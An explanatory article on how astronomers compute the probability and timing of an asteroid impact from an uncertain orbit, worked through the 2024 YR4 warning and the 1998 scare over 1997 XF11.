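# Impact probability and impact timing: what an uncertain orbit says about whether and when an object will hit the Earth

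## What an impact warning says

An impact warning is an official notice that a known asteroid or comet has some chance of hitting the Earth on a stated date. It gives the probability and time of the impact, which astronomers calculate from the object's orbit, sometimes years ahead. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of asteroid observers and modellers, issued a warning for 2024 YR4, an asteroid that a telescope in Chile had discovered a month earlier. The network gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

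In the notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), IAWN estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. It expected an impact to cause severe blast damage, which could reach 50 km from the site if the asteroid was at the upper end of that range. The asteroid could hit anywhere along a strip crossing the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. Telescopes would be able to follow it until early April 2025 and then not again until June 2028, when its orbit would bring it back towards the Earth. IAWN thought the impact probability might rise to a couple of tens of per cent by April, but would more likely fall below 1%, the threshold for sending out notices. The probability rose further, then fell below 1% in late February 2025. The orbit in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a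 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) rules out an Earth impact in the next hundred years.

An impact warning covers whether the object will hit, when, and where. In January 2025 astronomers could answer these questions with very different degrees of precision. They put the odds of an impact at about 1 in 77, and the possible impact sites lay along a strip running from one ocean to another across two continents. They could give a single date for any impact, and IAWN wrote that "if an impact occurs it will be on this date".

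*Soccer field-sized asteroid 2024 YR4 has 1 in 83 chance of impacting* (2025), a news article in The Watchers from the same date, also gives a time of day: 14:02 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference clock), give or take ten minutes. It presents this as the time when the asteroid would pass the Earth at a distance of about 106,200 km. But a margin that narrow makes sense only for a hit, since an asteroid that missed could pass hours earlier or later.

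Astronomers could give the hour of the possible impact years in advance, even though they thought it would almost certainly not happen. This is puzzling because people usually learn that something will happen before they learn the hour.

### The orbit behind the notice

2024 YR4 is a near-Earth object. NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) defines these as asteroids and comets whose perihelion, the point of the orbit closest to the Sun, is less than 1.3 astronomical units (au) from the Sun. Comets must also orbit the Sun in under 200 years. One au is the distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 150 million km. The Moon is about 380,000 km from the Earth. A near-Earth object need not come close to the Earth, because the definition requires only that its orbit reach the inner solar system, where the Earth's orbit also lies.

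The asteroid travels on a long ellipse. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, gives a semi-major axis (half the ellipse's length) of 2.5 au and an eccentricity of 0.66, where 0 means a circle and values closer to 1 mean longer, thinner ellipses. The asteroid's distance from the Sun therefore ranges from 2.5 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.85 au, inside the Earth's orbit, to 2.5 × (1 + 0.66) = 4.15 au, well beyond Mars. Its orbit is tilted only 3.5 degrees from the Earth's.

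The asteroid's period, the time it takes to complete one orbit, is about four years. By Kepler's third law, the period in years is the semi-major axis in au raised to the power 1.5, and 2.5 to that power is 3.95. The Earth completes four orbits in about that time, so every four years the two return to the same region of space and make what astronomers call a close approach. One occurred on 25 December 2024, at 2.2 times the Moon's distance, two days before the Chilean station of ATLAS (the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System) found the object. The next two are in 2028 and 2032.

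On the day of the notice, astronomers had positions for 2024 YR4 covering about five weeks of its four-year orbit. The asteroid was also moving almost straight away from the Earth, which made it hard to measure how its path curved, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025). Many slightly different orbits fitted the observations. Some of them led to an impact in 2032, but most did not.

The 1.3% probability reported for asteroid 2024 YR4 in January 2025 was the chance of an impact based on the evidence astronomers had. The asteroid's course was not random. It was already either on its way to a collision or not, but they could not yet tell which.

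### Standard deviation and conditional probability

The standard deviation comes up whenever astronomers discuss an uncertain orbit. Suppose somebody times the same walk to work on several hundred mornings and finds an average of 30 minutes. Most walks take close to 30 minutes and few take much more or less, so a graph of how often each time occurs peaks in the middle and falls evenly on both sides. This shape is called a bell curve, or normal distribution. The standard deviation, which scientists write with the Greek letter sigma, measures its width. If sigma is two minutes, about 68% of the walks take between 28 and 32 minutes, about 95% take between 26 and 34, and about 99.7% take between 24 and 36.

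Astronomers treat their measurement errors the same way, and they use the same kind of curve to describe an asteroid's possible positions on a future date. The best estimate is at the middle of the curve, and sigma measures how far from it the true value may plausibly be. Some authors quote one sigma after a "±" sign and others quote three, so the margins given for the same orbit can differ by a factor of three.

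The other idea is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Imagine a village with one train a day, which arrives at 14:10, and a friend who has a 1-in-50 chance of visiting on Saturday. The chance that she steps onto the platform at 14:10 on Saturday is 1 in 50. The chance that she arrives at 14:10, supposing that she comes at all, is close to 1. Her host can be sure of the time and still not bother to make up the spare bed. In symbols, the probability of A given B is

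P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

where B is here the visit and A the arrival at 14:10. The numerator and the denominator are both 1 in 50, and their ratio is 1.

IAWN's sentence about the date has the same form. If we draw 1,000 possible orbits for 2024 YR4, choosing those that fit the observations better more often, an impact probability of 1.3% means that about 13 of them hit the Earth in the 2032 encounter and 987 miss. The predicted date comes only from the 13, all of which hit on 22 December. Those 13 can agree closely on the time even though they are a very small part of the whole, so an exact time such as "14:02" is no evidence that an impact is likely, although a newspaper reader may well take it for that.

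The Watchers counted six possible impacts between 2032 and 2074, the most probable in December 2032. The 1.3% is the probability of an impact on that date, and IAWN's "if" refers only to the 2032 encounter, which held nearly all of the risk.

Conditional probability shows that there is no contradiction in knowing when an object would hit more precisely than whether it will hit. It does not explain why the possible hits fall within minutes of each other while the misses are spread over many hours. That explanation depends on how the two bodies move.

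### Who computes the probability

Observers around the world send the positions they measure to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the official collecting point for data on small solar system bodies. Three systems use these data to fit an orbit to each object and search for possible impacts. CNEOS, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, runs Sentry. ESA's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, near Rome, runs Aegis. The third is NEODyS, the Near-Earth Objects Dynamic Site, which began at the University of Pisa.

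The impact monitoring systems NEODyS and Sentry grew out of a scare in 1998, when Brian Marsden, then director of the Minor Planet Center, predicted that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a kilometre across, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028. The threat was ruled out after a debate among astronomers and in the press. According to *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024), the episode convinced astronomers that they needed a systematic way of checking for impacts. NEODyS started in 1999 and Sentry soon after. ESA relied on NEODyS's results until it began its own impact monitoring in November 2020.

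The three systems compute their results separately, and Fenucci and colleagues call those results completely independent, but all three use the same observations. Aegis and NEODyS are also related, since the company that wrote Aegis is an offshoot of the Pisa research group and Aegis grew out of the programs that NEODyS uses. Agreement among the three protects well against a programming error or an odd decision by one team, but less well against a fault in the observations.

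Such decisions affected the estimates in the week before the notice. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, records that around 21 January CNEOS estimated the impact probability at 0.5%, ESA's centre at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. Specialists from the three met on 22 and 23 January to find out why the estimates differed. Farnocchia, who computes orbits at CNEOS, reported that they compared how much weight each team gave to each observation, which observations each had thrown out, and how each allowed for errors in the recorded times. They accepted that small differences would remain but agreed that all three should cross 1% at the same time, and all three did so on 27 January.

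The simultaneous crossing was therefore partly arranged and does not count as three separate discoveries. The estimates stayed close afterwards. On 29 January ESA published a figure of 1.2% and IAWN's notice had 1.3%, a difference of no practical importance.

### Who issues the warning

The centres publish their figures on the web. IAWN, which NASA coordinates, issues formal warnings. Its functions also include discovering, tracking and physically studying potentially hazardous objects, and maintaining a recognised clearing house for observations. IAWN's coordinating officer, at NASA, sent its notice on 2024 YR4 to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes such information to the member states, and to the chair of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG).

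IAWN deals with what astronomers know about an object, and its companion body, SMPAG, deals with what space agencies might do about it. ESA chairs SMPAG, which describes its main purpose as preparing an international response to a threat by exchanging information, developing options for joint research and missions, and planning. The United Nations endorsed the group in 2013, and the Office for Outer Space Affairs is its permanent secretariat. On 31 January 2025, two days after the notice, SMPAG met online and concluded that it was too early for immediate action.

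Most objects with some chance of impact never prompt a notice and appear only on a risk list, a public table of every known object with a computed impact probability above zero. Aegis searches a hundred years ahead for possible impacts. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 2,221 objects on its list, out of 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets, or roughly one in twenty. The probabilities are usually very low. When 2024 YR4 passed 1%, NASA stated that no other known large asteroid was above that level.

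The list can include only known objects. Fenucci and colleagues cite population models that predict about a million near-Earth objects larger than 30 metres, and the number of known near-Earth objects of all sizes is less than a twentieth of that. The list also changes quickly. The asteroid 2026 WM3 joined ESA's list at the end of November 2026 with one possible impact, in 2045, and the probability of that impact began to fall before the month ended.

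## From telescope measurements to a set of possible orbits

Risk lists depend on orbits that astronomers work out from photographs of the sky. An observer photographs the object against stars of known position and measures two angles, right ascension and declination, which work on the sky like longitude and latitude on the ground. Astronomers call this astrometry and give its errors in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree) or milliarcseconds (1/1,000 of an arcsecond). At a distance of 1 au, one arcsecond spans about 725 km, and at shorter distances it spans proportionally less.

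A photograph gives an object's direction at a known time but not its distance. Astronomers infer the distance from how that direction changes over days and weeks as the object and the Earth travel around the Sun.

### Six unknowns

Under gravity, an object's position and velocity at one moment determine the rest of its path. Position and velocity take three numbers each, so an orbit has six unknowns. Astronomers often convert these six numbers into six orbital elements. The semi-major axis and eccentricity give the size and shape of the ellipse, three angles give its orientation in space, and the time of a perihelion passage gives the object's place along it.

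Each photograph gives two angles, so astronomers need at least three photographs to determine an orbit's six unknowns. Measurements contain errors, so no orbit fits all of them exactly. Astronomers therefore collect as many as they can and use a method called least squares to find the orbit that fits best overall. The method had its first remarkable success with Ceres, the first asteroid discovered. Giuseppe Piazzi found it in 1801 and soon lost it in the Sun's glare (Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues, 2015, *Orbits, Long-Term Predictions, and Impact Monitoring*). Carl Friedrich Gauss computed an orbit from Piazzi's observations and correctly predicted where Ceres would reappear.

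### Weighted least squares

The computation starts from a rough orbit. For the time of each observation, a program calculates where the object would appear if it followed that orbit, allowing for the pull of the Sun and the planets. The difference between the observed value and the predicted one is the residual. The program then adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the error that astronomers expect in that measurement:

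Q = (e₁/σ₁)² + (e₂/σ₂)² + … + (eₘ/σₘ)²

Here e₁ is the first residual, σ₁ is the expected error (one sigma) of the first measurement, and m is the number of measured angles. Dividing by sigma makes precise measurements count for more. A residual of 0.2 arcseconds adds 4 to Q if sigma is 0.1 arcseconds and 1 if sigma is 0.2. The nominal orbit is the one with the smallest Q.

Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, write the same sum as Q = eᵀWe, where e is the column of all residuals and W is a table of weights with the values 1/σ² along its diagonal. The program improves the rough orbit with this correction:

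x_new = x_old − C⁻¹ Bᵀ W e, with C = Bᵀ W B

The letter x stands for the six unknowns. B, the design matrix, lists how much each residual changes when each unknown changes slightly. The product BᵀWe combines the weighted residuals into six numbers that show how Q changes with each unknown. C, the information matrix, measures how steeply Q rises as the orbit moves away from the best fit, and multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, turns those six numbers into corrections of the right size. Because B is accurate only for small changes, the program recomputes everything from the new orbit and repeats the step until the corrections become negligible. Milani (2014), in *Four Lectures on Impact Monitoring*, warns that the procedure may not settle on an answer if the first guess is poor.

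In an example with one unknown, two observers measure the same angle. One gets 10.0 arcseconds with a sigma of 0.1, and the other gets 10.6 with a sigma of 0.2. The weights are 1/0.1² = 100 and 1/0.2² = 25, so C is 125. Starting from a guess of 10.0, the residuals are 0 and 0.6, and the correction is (100 × 0 + 25 × 0.6)/125 = 0.12. The best value is therefore 10.12, much closer to the more precise measurement, and Q falls from 9 to 7.2. One step is enough because the prediction changes in exact proportion to the unknown.

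### The covariance matrix

The same calculation gives the uncertainty of the answer, as the inverse of the information matrix:

Γ = C⁻¹

The more information the measurements contain, the smaller the uncertainty. In the example, Γ is 1/125, and its square root, 0.09 arcseconds, is the sigma of the combined value. For an orbit, Γ is the six-by-six covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the squares of the unknowns' sigmas, and each of the other entries describes how the errors in two of the unknowns vary together.

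Those other entries matter a great deal for 2024 YR4. *The discovery and characterization of Earth-crossing asteroid 2024 YR4* (Bolin, Hanuš and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements JPL computed on 1 March 2025 from about 440 observations. The semi-major axis a was 2.5158656 au with a sigma of 0.0000235 au, about 3,500 km, and the eccentricity e was 0.6615479 with a sigma of 0.0000034. The perihelion distance is a(1 − e). Its sigma would be about 1,700 km if the two errors were independent, but it was actually 73 km. The errors nearly cancel because an orbit with a slightly larger semi-major axis fits the observations only if it is also slightly more elongated. Telescopes had followed the asteroid only in the part of its orbit near the Sun, so every acceptable orbit had to agree there, but the orbits could differ by thousands of kilometres at the far end.

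The uncertainty region consists of the orbits whose Q is not much higher than the minimum. For a well-observed object it is close to an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in six dimensions. In a form equivalent to the one in *Improving impact monitoring through Line Of Variations densification* (2020), it contains every x for which

(x − x*)ᵀ C (x − x*) ≤ k²

where x* is the nominal orbit and k is the number of sigmas. Roa and colleagues take k = 7 for Sentry-II, an impact monitoring system they developed at JPL, which leaves a chance of less than 1 in 100 million that the true orbit lies outside.

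That figure is reliable only if astronomers have estimated the measurement errors correctly. The residuals do not appear in the formula for C, so the two observers in the example would have got a sigma of 0.09 even if their measurements had been identical. They actually disagreed by 0.6 arcseconds, which should raise doubts about the sigmas they quoted. If a team underestimates its errors, its uncertainty region will be too small, and nothing in the matrix will show the mistake. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025) stress in *Reweighting the Observations* that the reliability of an orbit depends strongly on how astronomers assign the weights.

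Timing errors can make an asteroid's measured position wrong. When ATLAS discovered 2024 YR4, the asteroid was crossing the sky at 23 arcseconds a minute, so a clock that was wrong by one second would have shifted its measured position by about 0.4 arcseconds, twice the error that ATLAS reported. *Advancing orbit determination and impact monitoring with ADES and high-precision astrometry* (Fenucci, 2025) recommends the newer format for submitting observations, which lets observers report their own uncertainties in both position and time. Astronomers also discard measurements that fit badly. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026), which includes a test on 2024 YR4, rejects any measurement whose residual exceeds three sigma.

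The one good check on the result for this asteroid came in February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) found it again, half a sigma from its predicted position. The region was therefore not obviously too small.

### Why the region is long and thin

An error in the size of an orbit is also an error in its period, and the effect adds up with every revolution. Because of the exponent in Kepler's third law, T = a^1.5, a small percentage error in the semi-major axis a produces an error 1.5 times as large in the period T:

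ΔT/T = 1.5 × Δa/a

For 2024 YR4 a is 2.516 au, or 376 million km, and T is 3.99 years, or about 34,980 hours. Suppose that the semi-major axis is wrong by 3,600 km, almost exactly its sigma on 1 March 2025. Then:

- Δa/a = 3,600 / 376,000,000 = 0.0000096
- ΔT/T = 1.5 × 0.0000096 = 0.0000144
- ΔT = 0.0000144 × 34,980 hours = 0.50 hours
- After two revolutions, from 2024 to 2032, the error is 2 × 0.50 = 1.0 hour.

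The asteroid arrives an hour late if its true orbit is larger than the nominal one, or an hour early if it is smaller. Near the Earth's orbit it moves at about 38 km per second relative to the Sun, so it travels about 137,000 km in an hour, more than a third of the distance to the Moon. This calculation leaves out the gravity of the planets, including the Earth's when the asteroid passes in 2028, so the real figure was somewhat different.

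The other errors do not accumulate with each revolution. If the tilt of the orbit is slightly wrong, the object is displaced sideways by the same small amount every time around. In March 2025, the sigma for the tilt corresponded to about 32 km at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The time of the last perihelion passage, on 22 November 2024, had a sigma of only three seconds. Astronomers knew the asteroid's path almost exactly, but they were still unsure by an hour when it would come round again in 2032.

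In matrix form the growth follows from the rule that Milani gives for carrying the uncertainty forward in time:

Γ(t) = Φ Γ(0) Φᵀ

The matrix Φ describes how small changes in the starting values affect the position and velocity at the later date. The entries that link orbit size to position along the orbit keep growing with time, so the region of possible positions stretches along the direction of motion.

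Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, where they drew 10,000 possible orbits for 2024 YR4 from its covariance matrix to study whether it could hit the Moon. The possible impact sites formed a long, narrow track across the Moon's surface. They explain that the track was narrow because the plane of the orbit was well known, and long because the asteroid's position along the orbit was uncertain.

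### The line of variations

Because one direction of uncertainty is so much larger than the others, astronomers can often treat a six-dimensional problem as if it had one dimension. Farnocchia (2016), in *Impact hazard monitoring*, calls the longest axis of the uncertainty region the weak direction. Mathematically it is the eigenvector of Γ that belongs to the largest eigenvalue, meaning the direction in which the variance is greatest. The line of variations is the curve that runs through the nominal orbit along this direction. While the region is a true ellipsoid, the curve is a straight line,

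x(k) = x* + kV

where V is the weak direction, scaled here to a length of one sigma. An orbit with k = 0 is the nominal one, and orbits with k = 1 and k = −1 lie one sigma away on either side. In general the line bends, and programs trace it in short steps, correcting the other five dimensions to the best fit at each step. On the line of variations of 2024 YR4, the semi-major axis grows steadily from one end to the other and the eccentricity grows with it, so that the perihelion distance hardly changes and the asteroid arrives later and later in 2032.

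Milani, Sansaturio and colleagues, in *Multiple solutions for asteroid orbits*, developed the method of taking sample orbits along this line. It works well when the region is very thin. Farnocchia's example is Apophis, an asteroid a few hundred metres across that seemed in December 2004 to have about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. The strip of its possible positions at that encounter was only about 100 km wide. Choosing the line takes some judgement, because the weak direction depends on the coordinates and units that astronomers use to describe the orbit. The method is least reliable when observations cover a very short time or when forces other than gravity matter.

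### Planets and sunlight

When an asteroid passes near a planet, the planet would pull it slightly differently at two possible positions a few thousand kilometres apart, and the two resulting orbits can drift apart much faster than before. The encounter can also change the orbit itself. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, calculate that the asteroid's period was 4.05 years until it passed the Earth in December 2024, and that this encounter shortened it to almost exactly four years. Its earlier passes were therefore not exact repeats of the later ones.

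The other disturbance is the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push from heat that the object radiates. Sunlight warms a rotating asteroid, and its surface is hottest some time after local noon, as on the Earth. The warmer side radiates more heat than the opposite side, which pushes the asteroid the other way. The push makes the orbit grow if the asteroid spins in the same direction as it orbits, and shrink if it spins the opposite way. Small asteroids drift faster than large ones of the same kind because they have more surface area for their mass.

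The push is tiny but lasts for as long as the asteroid orbits. A steady drift makes the error in the semi-major axis grow in proportion to time and the error in arrival time grow in proportion to time squared, so ten times as many revolutions give roughly a hundred times the timing error. Astronomers usually cannot calculate the drift in advance, because it depends on the asteroid's spin, density and surface. For a few very well-observed objects, they add it to the fit as a seventh unknown. SpaceDyS, the company whose website hosts NEODyS, lists four asteroids on its risk pages that need this treatment. For 2024 YR4, the effect hardly mattered over the few years to 2032. Allowing for it widened the predicted range by only 5% in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*.

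### The campaign of 2025

To shrink the uncertainty region, astronomers mainly need to observe the object over a longer stretch of its orbit, called the observation arc. They can extend the arc forwards with new observations or backwards with old images in which the object went unnoticed. They ruled out a 2029 impact by Apophis within days of finding it in images taken three months before its discovery. Radar also helps, because it directly measures distance and speed along the line of sight. *Asteroid and Comet Orbits Using Radar Data* (Yeomans, Chodas and colleagues, 1992) combined radar and photographic data for 30 asteroids and four comets. Radar later helped to settle the orbit of Apophis.

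Astronomers depended on photographs to measure the position of 2024 YR4. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations from 63 stations in less than six months, which give about a thousand measured angles for determining the orbit's six unknowns. One of the observers in the first hours was an independent astronomer in Japan with a 26 cm telescope. The asteroid became about 10,000 times fainter between 27 December and 23 March, when the Very Large Telescope in Chile made the last detection from the ground. By then only the largest telescopes could see the asteroid, and the final image combined 55 exposures.

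Borzych reports that 24 of the observatories supplied the most useful positions. By late January the recent end of the arc was so well covered that the few observations from around the discovery limited the precision of the orbit. The asteroid was so close to the Earth around its discovery that even a crude measurement fixed its position to within a few kilometres. ATLAS found a faint trail in an image from 25 December with an error of 1.6 arcseconds along the direction of motion, which is roughly 6 km at the asteroid's distance of about 830,000 km. On 7 February, when the asteroid was 0.4 au away, a measurement good to 0.1 arcseconds would have fixed its position only to within 29 km. Astronomers therefore remeasured several of the earliest images with better software.

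JWST extended the arc further. Micheli and colleagues judged that only positions better than about 50 milliarcseconds would improve the orbit at that stage, and that only a space telescope could provide them for such a faint object. On 8 March 2025 JWST yielded ten usable positions, with errors of about 10 milliarcseconds across the direction of motion and 30 along it. On 26 March the asteroid was fainter, and the team obtained a single position good to 40 milliarcseconds. The last position, from 11 May, had an error of 120 milliarcseconds, and the asteroid was barely above the noise. JWST's 2025 data improved the prediction for 2032 by about 20%, far less than the 32-fold improvement from its 2026 observations, when the arc was eight months longer.

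### The search for older images

An image taken before the discovery could have narrowed the range of possible orbits much more. The asteroid was within reach of large telescopes in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The best chance was in 2016, when it was about eight times brighter than in 2012 and thirteen times brighter than in 2020. Deen and Lam traced the orbit back to September 2016 and found a three-sigma region on the sky about 2,170 arcseconds long, somewhat more than the width of the full Moon, and a quarter of an arcsecond wide. Searchers therefore had to check only a thin line across each image. Finding the asteroid anywhere on that line would have shown where it was along its orbit eight years before its discovery.

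Micheli and colleagues, with the teams of several sky surveys, searched archived images for the asteroid and did not find it. The most promising images were four from a telescope in Arizona on 2 September 2016, which included the stretch of sky where the asteroid would have been if it was going to hit the Earth in 2032. Its absence there would have ruled out the impact. But it would have been near the faintest brightness the images could record, so the searchers could not tell whether it was absent or too faint to see. By the end of the observing campaign, that stretch had narrowed and only one of the images still covered it. In that image, part of the line of possible positions fell into a gap between two detector chips.

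Deen and Lam later obtained nine unreleased images from a survey at Palomar Observatory in California, taken between 25 August and 3 September 2016. Only one faint source appeared along the line in the right places on successive nights, and they put the odds of random noise producing it at about 5 in a billion. It was too faint or contaminated to measure in two of the nine images. If the source is the asteroid, adding its 2016 positions to their fit of the 2024–2025 observations reduces the uncertainty in the semi-major axis at the start of 2029 from about 400 km to 1.2 km.

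JPL's 2026 orbit does not use these positions, so it provides an independent test. Its predicted path for 2032 lies about one sigma from Deen and Lam's. A false detection at a random point on the line would come that close only a few percent of the time, so the identification is probably right. Ground-based telescopes can check it directly in 2028, when Deen and Lam's orbit predicts the asteroid's position in the sky to within half an arcsecond.

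## Comparing the possible orbits with the Earth's position

To find out whether any of the possible orbits leads to an impact, a program follows each one forward in time and finds the dates when the object comes near the Earth. For each approach, it then calculates whether the object would hit. This is hard to picture because both bodies are moving and the Earth's gravity bends the object's path in the last hours. Astronomers simplify the problem by describing the object's motion relative to the Earth and plotting all the possible passages on one plane.

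### The target plane

Relative to the Earth, an approaching asteroid moves in an almost straight line until the Earth's gravity begins to bend its path. Its approach speed, v∞ or U, is its speed along this line. The target plane, or b-plane, passes through the Earth's centre at right angles to the line.

Each point on the plane marks where the object would cross it on one possible passage if the Earth had no gravity. The distance from that point to the Earth's centre is the impact parameter, b. Gravity pulls the real object closer than b, but b determines how close it comes for a given approach speed, so the point alone shows whether the object hits.

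Each possible orbit has its own plane, but orbits that fit the same observations arrive from such similar directions that astronomers can plot them together on one plane. In *Target Plane Confidence Boundaries*, Milani and Valsecchi use a variant called the modified target plane, which is at right angles to the object's velocity at its closest approach, after Earth's gravity has bent its path.

### Distance between the orbits, and timing

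Two aircraft whose routes cross on the map can collide only if they reach the crossing at the same height and the same time. A height difference of 300 metres or a gap of ten minutes between them prevents a collision.

For an asteroid and the Earth, the equivalent of the difference in height is the minimum orbit intersection distance (MOID), the smallest distance between the two orbits, regardless of where the bodies are on them. Two orbits may come close in more than one place. An asteroid like 2024 YR4 crosses the Earth's distance from the Sun once on its way in and once on its way out. The local MOID is the smallest distance between the orbits near the place of a particular encounter.

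Astronomers choose the axes of the target plane so that one coordinate, ξ (xi), is the local MOID and the other, ζ (zeta), depends on the timing. The impact parameter follows from Pythagoras's theorem:

b² = ξ² + ζ²

*Analytical framework for space debris collision avoidance maneuver design* (2020) uses the same two coordinates for satellites and calls ζ the time axis and ξ the geometry axis. A satellite operator can avoid debris by changing the satellite's arrival time, which moves it along ζ, or by changing the shape of its orbit, which moves it along ξ.

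The two effects separate because of how the axes point. As *Shallow Encounters' Impact on Asteroid Deflection Prediction and Implications on Trajectory Design* (2023) defines them, the ξ axis is at right angles both to the Earth's velocity around the Sun, V, and to the object's approach velocity, U. The ζ axis points opposite to the part of V that lies in the plane. An object that runs late is a short way back along its own orbit, and its velocity around the Sun is V + U. Since ξ is at right angles to both V and U, it is also at right angles to their sum, so a short delay does not change ξ. The point moves only along ζ:

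ζ = V sin θ × Δt

Here Δt is the delay and θ is the angle between V and U. A positive ζ means the object arrives late, after the Earth has moved on, and a negative ζ means it arrives early.

For 2024 YR4, the angle follows from a formula that Valsecchi, in *Immediate near-misses and resonant returns*, gives for the semi-major axis:

a = 1 / (1 − U² − 2U cos θ)

In the formula, a is in au and U is a fraction of the Earth's orbital speed, 29.8 km per second. NASA's risk table of 21 February 2025, reproduced by R&D World, lists an approach speed of 13.26 km per second, so U is 0.445. With a = 2.516 au, cos θ is 0.454 and θ is 63 degrees. V sin θ is then 26.5 km per second, so each minute of delay moves the asteroid's point on the target plane by about 1,600 km.

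### How gravity enlarges the Earth

The Earth hits more of the target plane than its own size would suggest, because its gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise pass by. Astronomers call this gravitational focusing. Two conservation laws give the size of the effect. Consider an object that just grazes the surface, at a distance R from the Earth's centre. Conservation of energy gives its speed there:

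v² = v∞² + v_esc²

The escape speed, v_esc, is 11.2 km per second at the Earth's surface. Conservation of angular momentum links that speed to the impact parameter:

b × v∞ = R × v

Putting the two together gives the largest impact parameter that still leads to a hit:

b_hit = R √(1 + v_esc²/v∞²)

For 2024 YR4 the square root is √(1 + 11.2²/13.26²) = 1.31. This increases the Earth's effective radius from 6,371 km to about 8,340 km, and the object hits if ξ² + ζ² is less than the square of the larger radius. The arrival times that lead to an impact span about ten minutes.

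The Earth's gravity acts on slower objects for longer, so the Earth is a larger target for them. The small asteroid 2012 TC4 passed the Earth in October 2017 with an approach speed of about 7 km per second. *The evolution of the Line of Variations at close encounters* (Valsecchi, Del Vigna and Ceccaroni, 2019) gives the Earth's effective radius for that encounter as 1.89 times its real radius, and the formula above gives the same figure.

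### From uncertainty region to strip

Each orbit in the uncertainty region crosses the target plane at one point. If the region is a small enough ellipsoid, these points fill an ellipse. Errors in the arrival time usually make the ellipse very long in the ζ direction.

Valsecchi, Del Vigna and Ceccaroni describe a simplified version they call the wire approximation. They imagine a stream of objects spaced out along the same orbit, so that only their arrival times differ. On the target plane, these objects form a straight line parallel to the ζ axis. Sentry and NEODyS allow for errors in all six unknowns, which gives the line some width and may tilt or bend it.

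At the end of the 2025 observing campaign, the asteroid's ζ for 22 December 2032 was −269,000 km with a sigma of 23,000 km, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. At 26.5 km per second, the asteroid would be 2 hours 49 minutes early, give or take 14 minutes. The near edge of the enlarged Earth was more than 11 sigma away. Orbits with ζ between −260,500 and −257,870 km would have hit the Moon, and that range began only 0.4 sigma from the nominal orbit. The February 2026 observations moved ζ to −280,610 km and cut its sigma to 720 km, which put the Moon 28 sigma away.

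Milani and Valsecchi point out that the ellipse only approximates the strip's shape, and can fail for an object that astronomers have seen at just one passage and that returns after many revolutions. In a simulated case with a few weeks of observations, the ellipse missed the Earth, but the true, curved region included collisions. Milani and Valsecchi recommend computing the ellipse first, then a curved boundary if the ellipse comes near the Earth, and then testing a large random sample of orbits if an impact looks possible from the curved boundary.

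If the strip crosses the enlarged Earth, an impact is possible, and its probability depends on how much of the strip the Earth covers. If the strip passes to one side of the Earth, the object will miss no matter when it arrives.

### The case of 1997 XF11

In March 1998 astronomers disagreed publicly over this point in the case of 1997 XF11, a kilometre-sized asteroid that Jim Scotti had discovered on 6 December 1997 with the Spacewatch telescope in Arizona. The scare over this asteroid led to NEODyS and Sentry. *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1999) gives a detailed account of the episode. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, took part in the dispute and was sharply critical of Brian Marsden.

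In February, Marsden calculated that the asteroid would pass the Earth in October 2028 at about 0.005 au, roughly twice the Moon's distance. In early March he added new positions from an observer in Texas, and the predicted distance dropped to 0.00031 au, or 46,000 km. He announced this on 11 March in a circular to astronomers, calling a passage within 0.002 au "virtually certain". In a note for the press he wrote that a collision was "not entirely out of the question".

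Marsden gave no probability, but other astronomers worked one out. Alan Harris of JPL e-mailed colleagues an estimate of 0.1% within two hours. The estimate assumes that the asteroid could pass anywhere in a circle around its predicted position, and divides the area of the Earth's disc by the area of the circle:

P = (R/ρ)²

where ρ is the radius of the circle. A result of 0.1% corresponds to a circle about 200,000 km in radius. For an asteroid of that size, a risk of one in a thousand on a known date would have been extraordinary.

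Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans of JPL obtained Marsden's latest data that evening and plotted the uncertainty region on the target plane. *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?* (Chodas and Yeomans, 1998) reports that the region was an ellipse more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide, rather than a circle. The ellipse missed the Earth, and the closest the asteroid could plausibly come was about 28,000 km. When Chodas tried to compute the impact probability, it was too small for his computer to represent, which meant it was less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

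Marsden's later correction gives a rough length for the region. In April he accepted that the miss distance could have been 3 to 4.5 million km, 10 to 15 times larger than 0.002 au. If the ellipse was a few million kilometres long and more than 1,000 times narrower than that, it was at most a few thousand kilometres wide. The gap between the ellipse and the Earth was several times that width.

The gap also follows from the distance between the two orbits. In a talk to the British Astronomical Association, Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, said that the orbits were 150,000 km apart in 1998 and that the distance was shrinking by about 4,000 km a year. Thirty years at that rate leaves

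150,000 − 30 × 4,000 = 30,000 km

in 2028, close to the minimum that Chodas and Yeomans found. The strip therefore ran past the Earth at a ξ of about 30,000 km, and no error in the arrival time could bring the asteroid closer than that.

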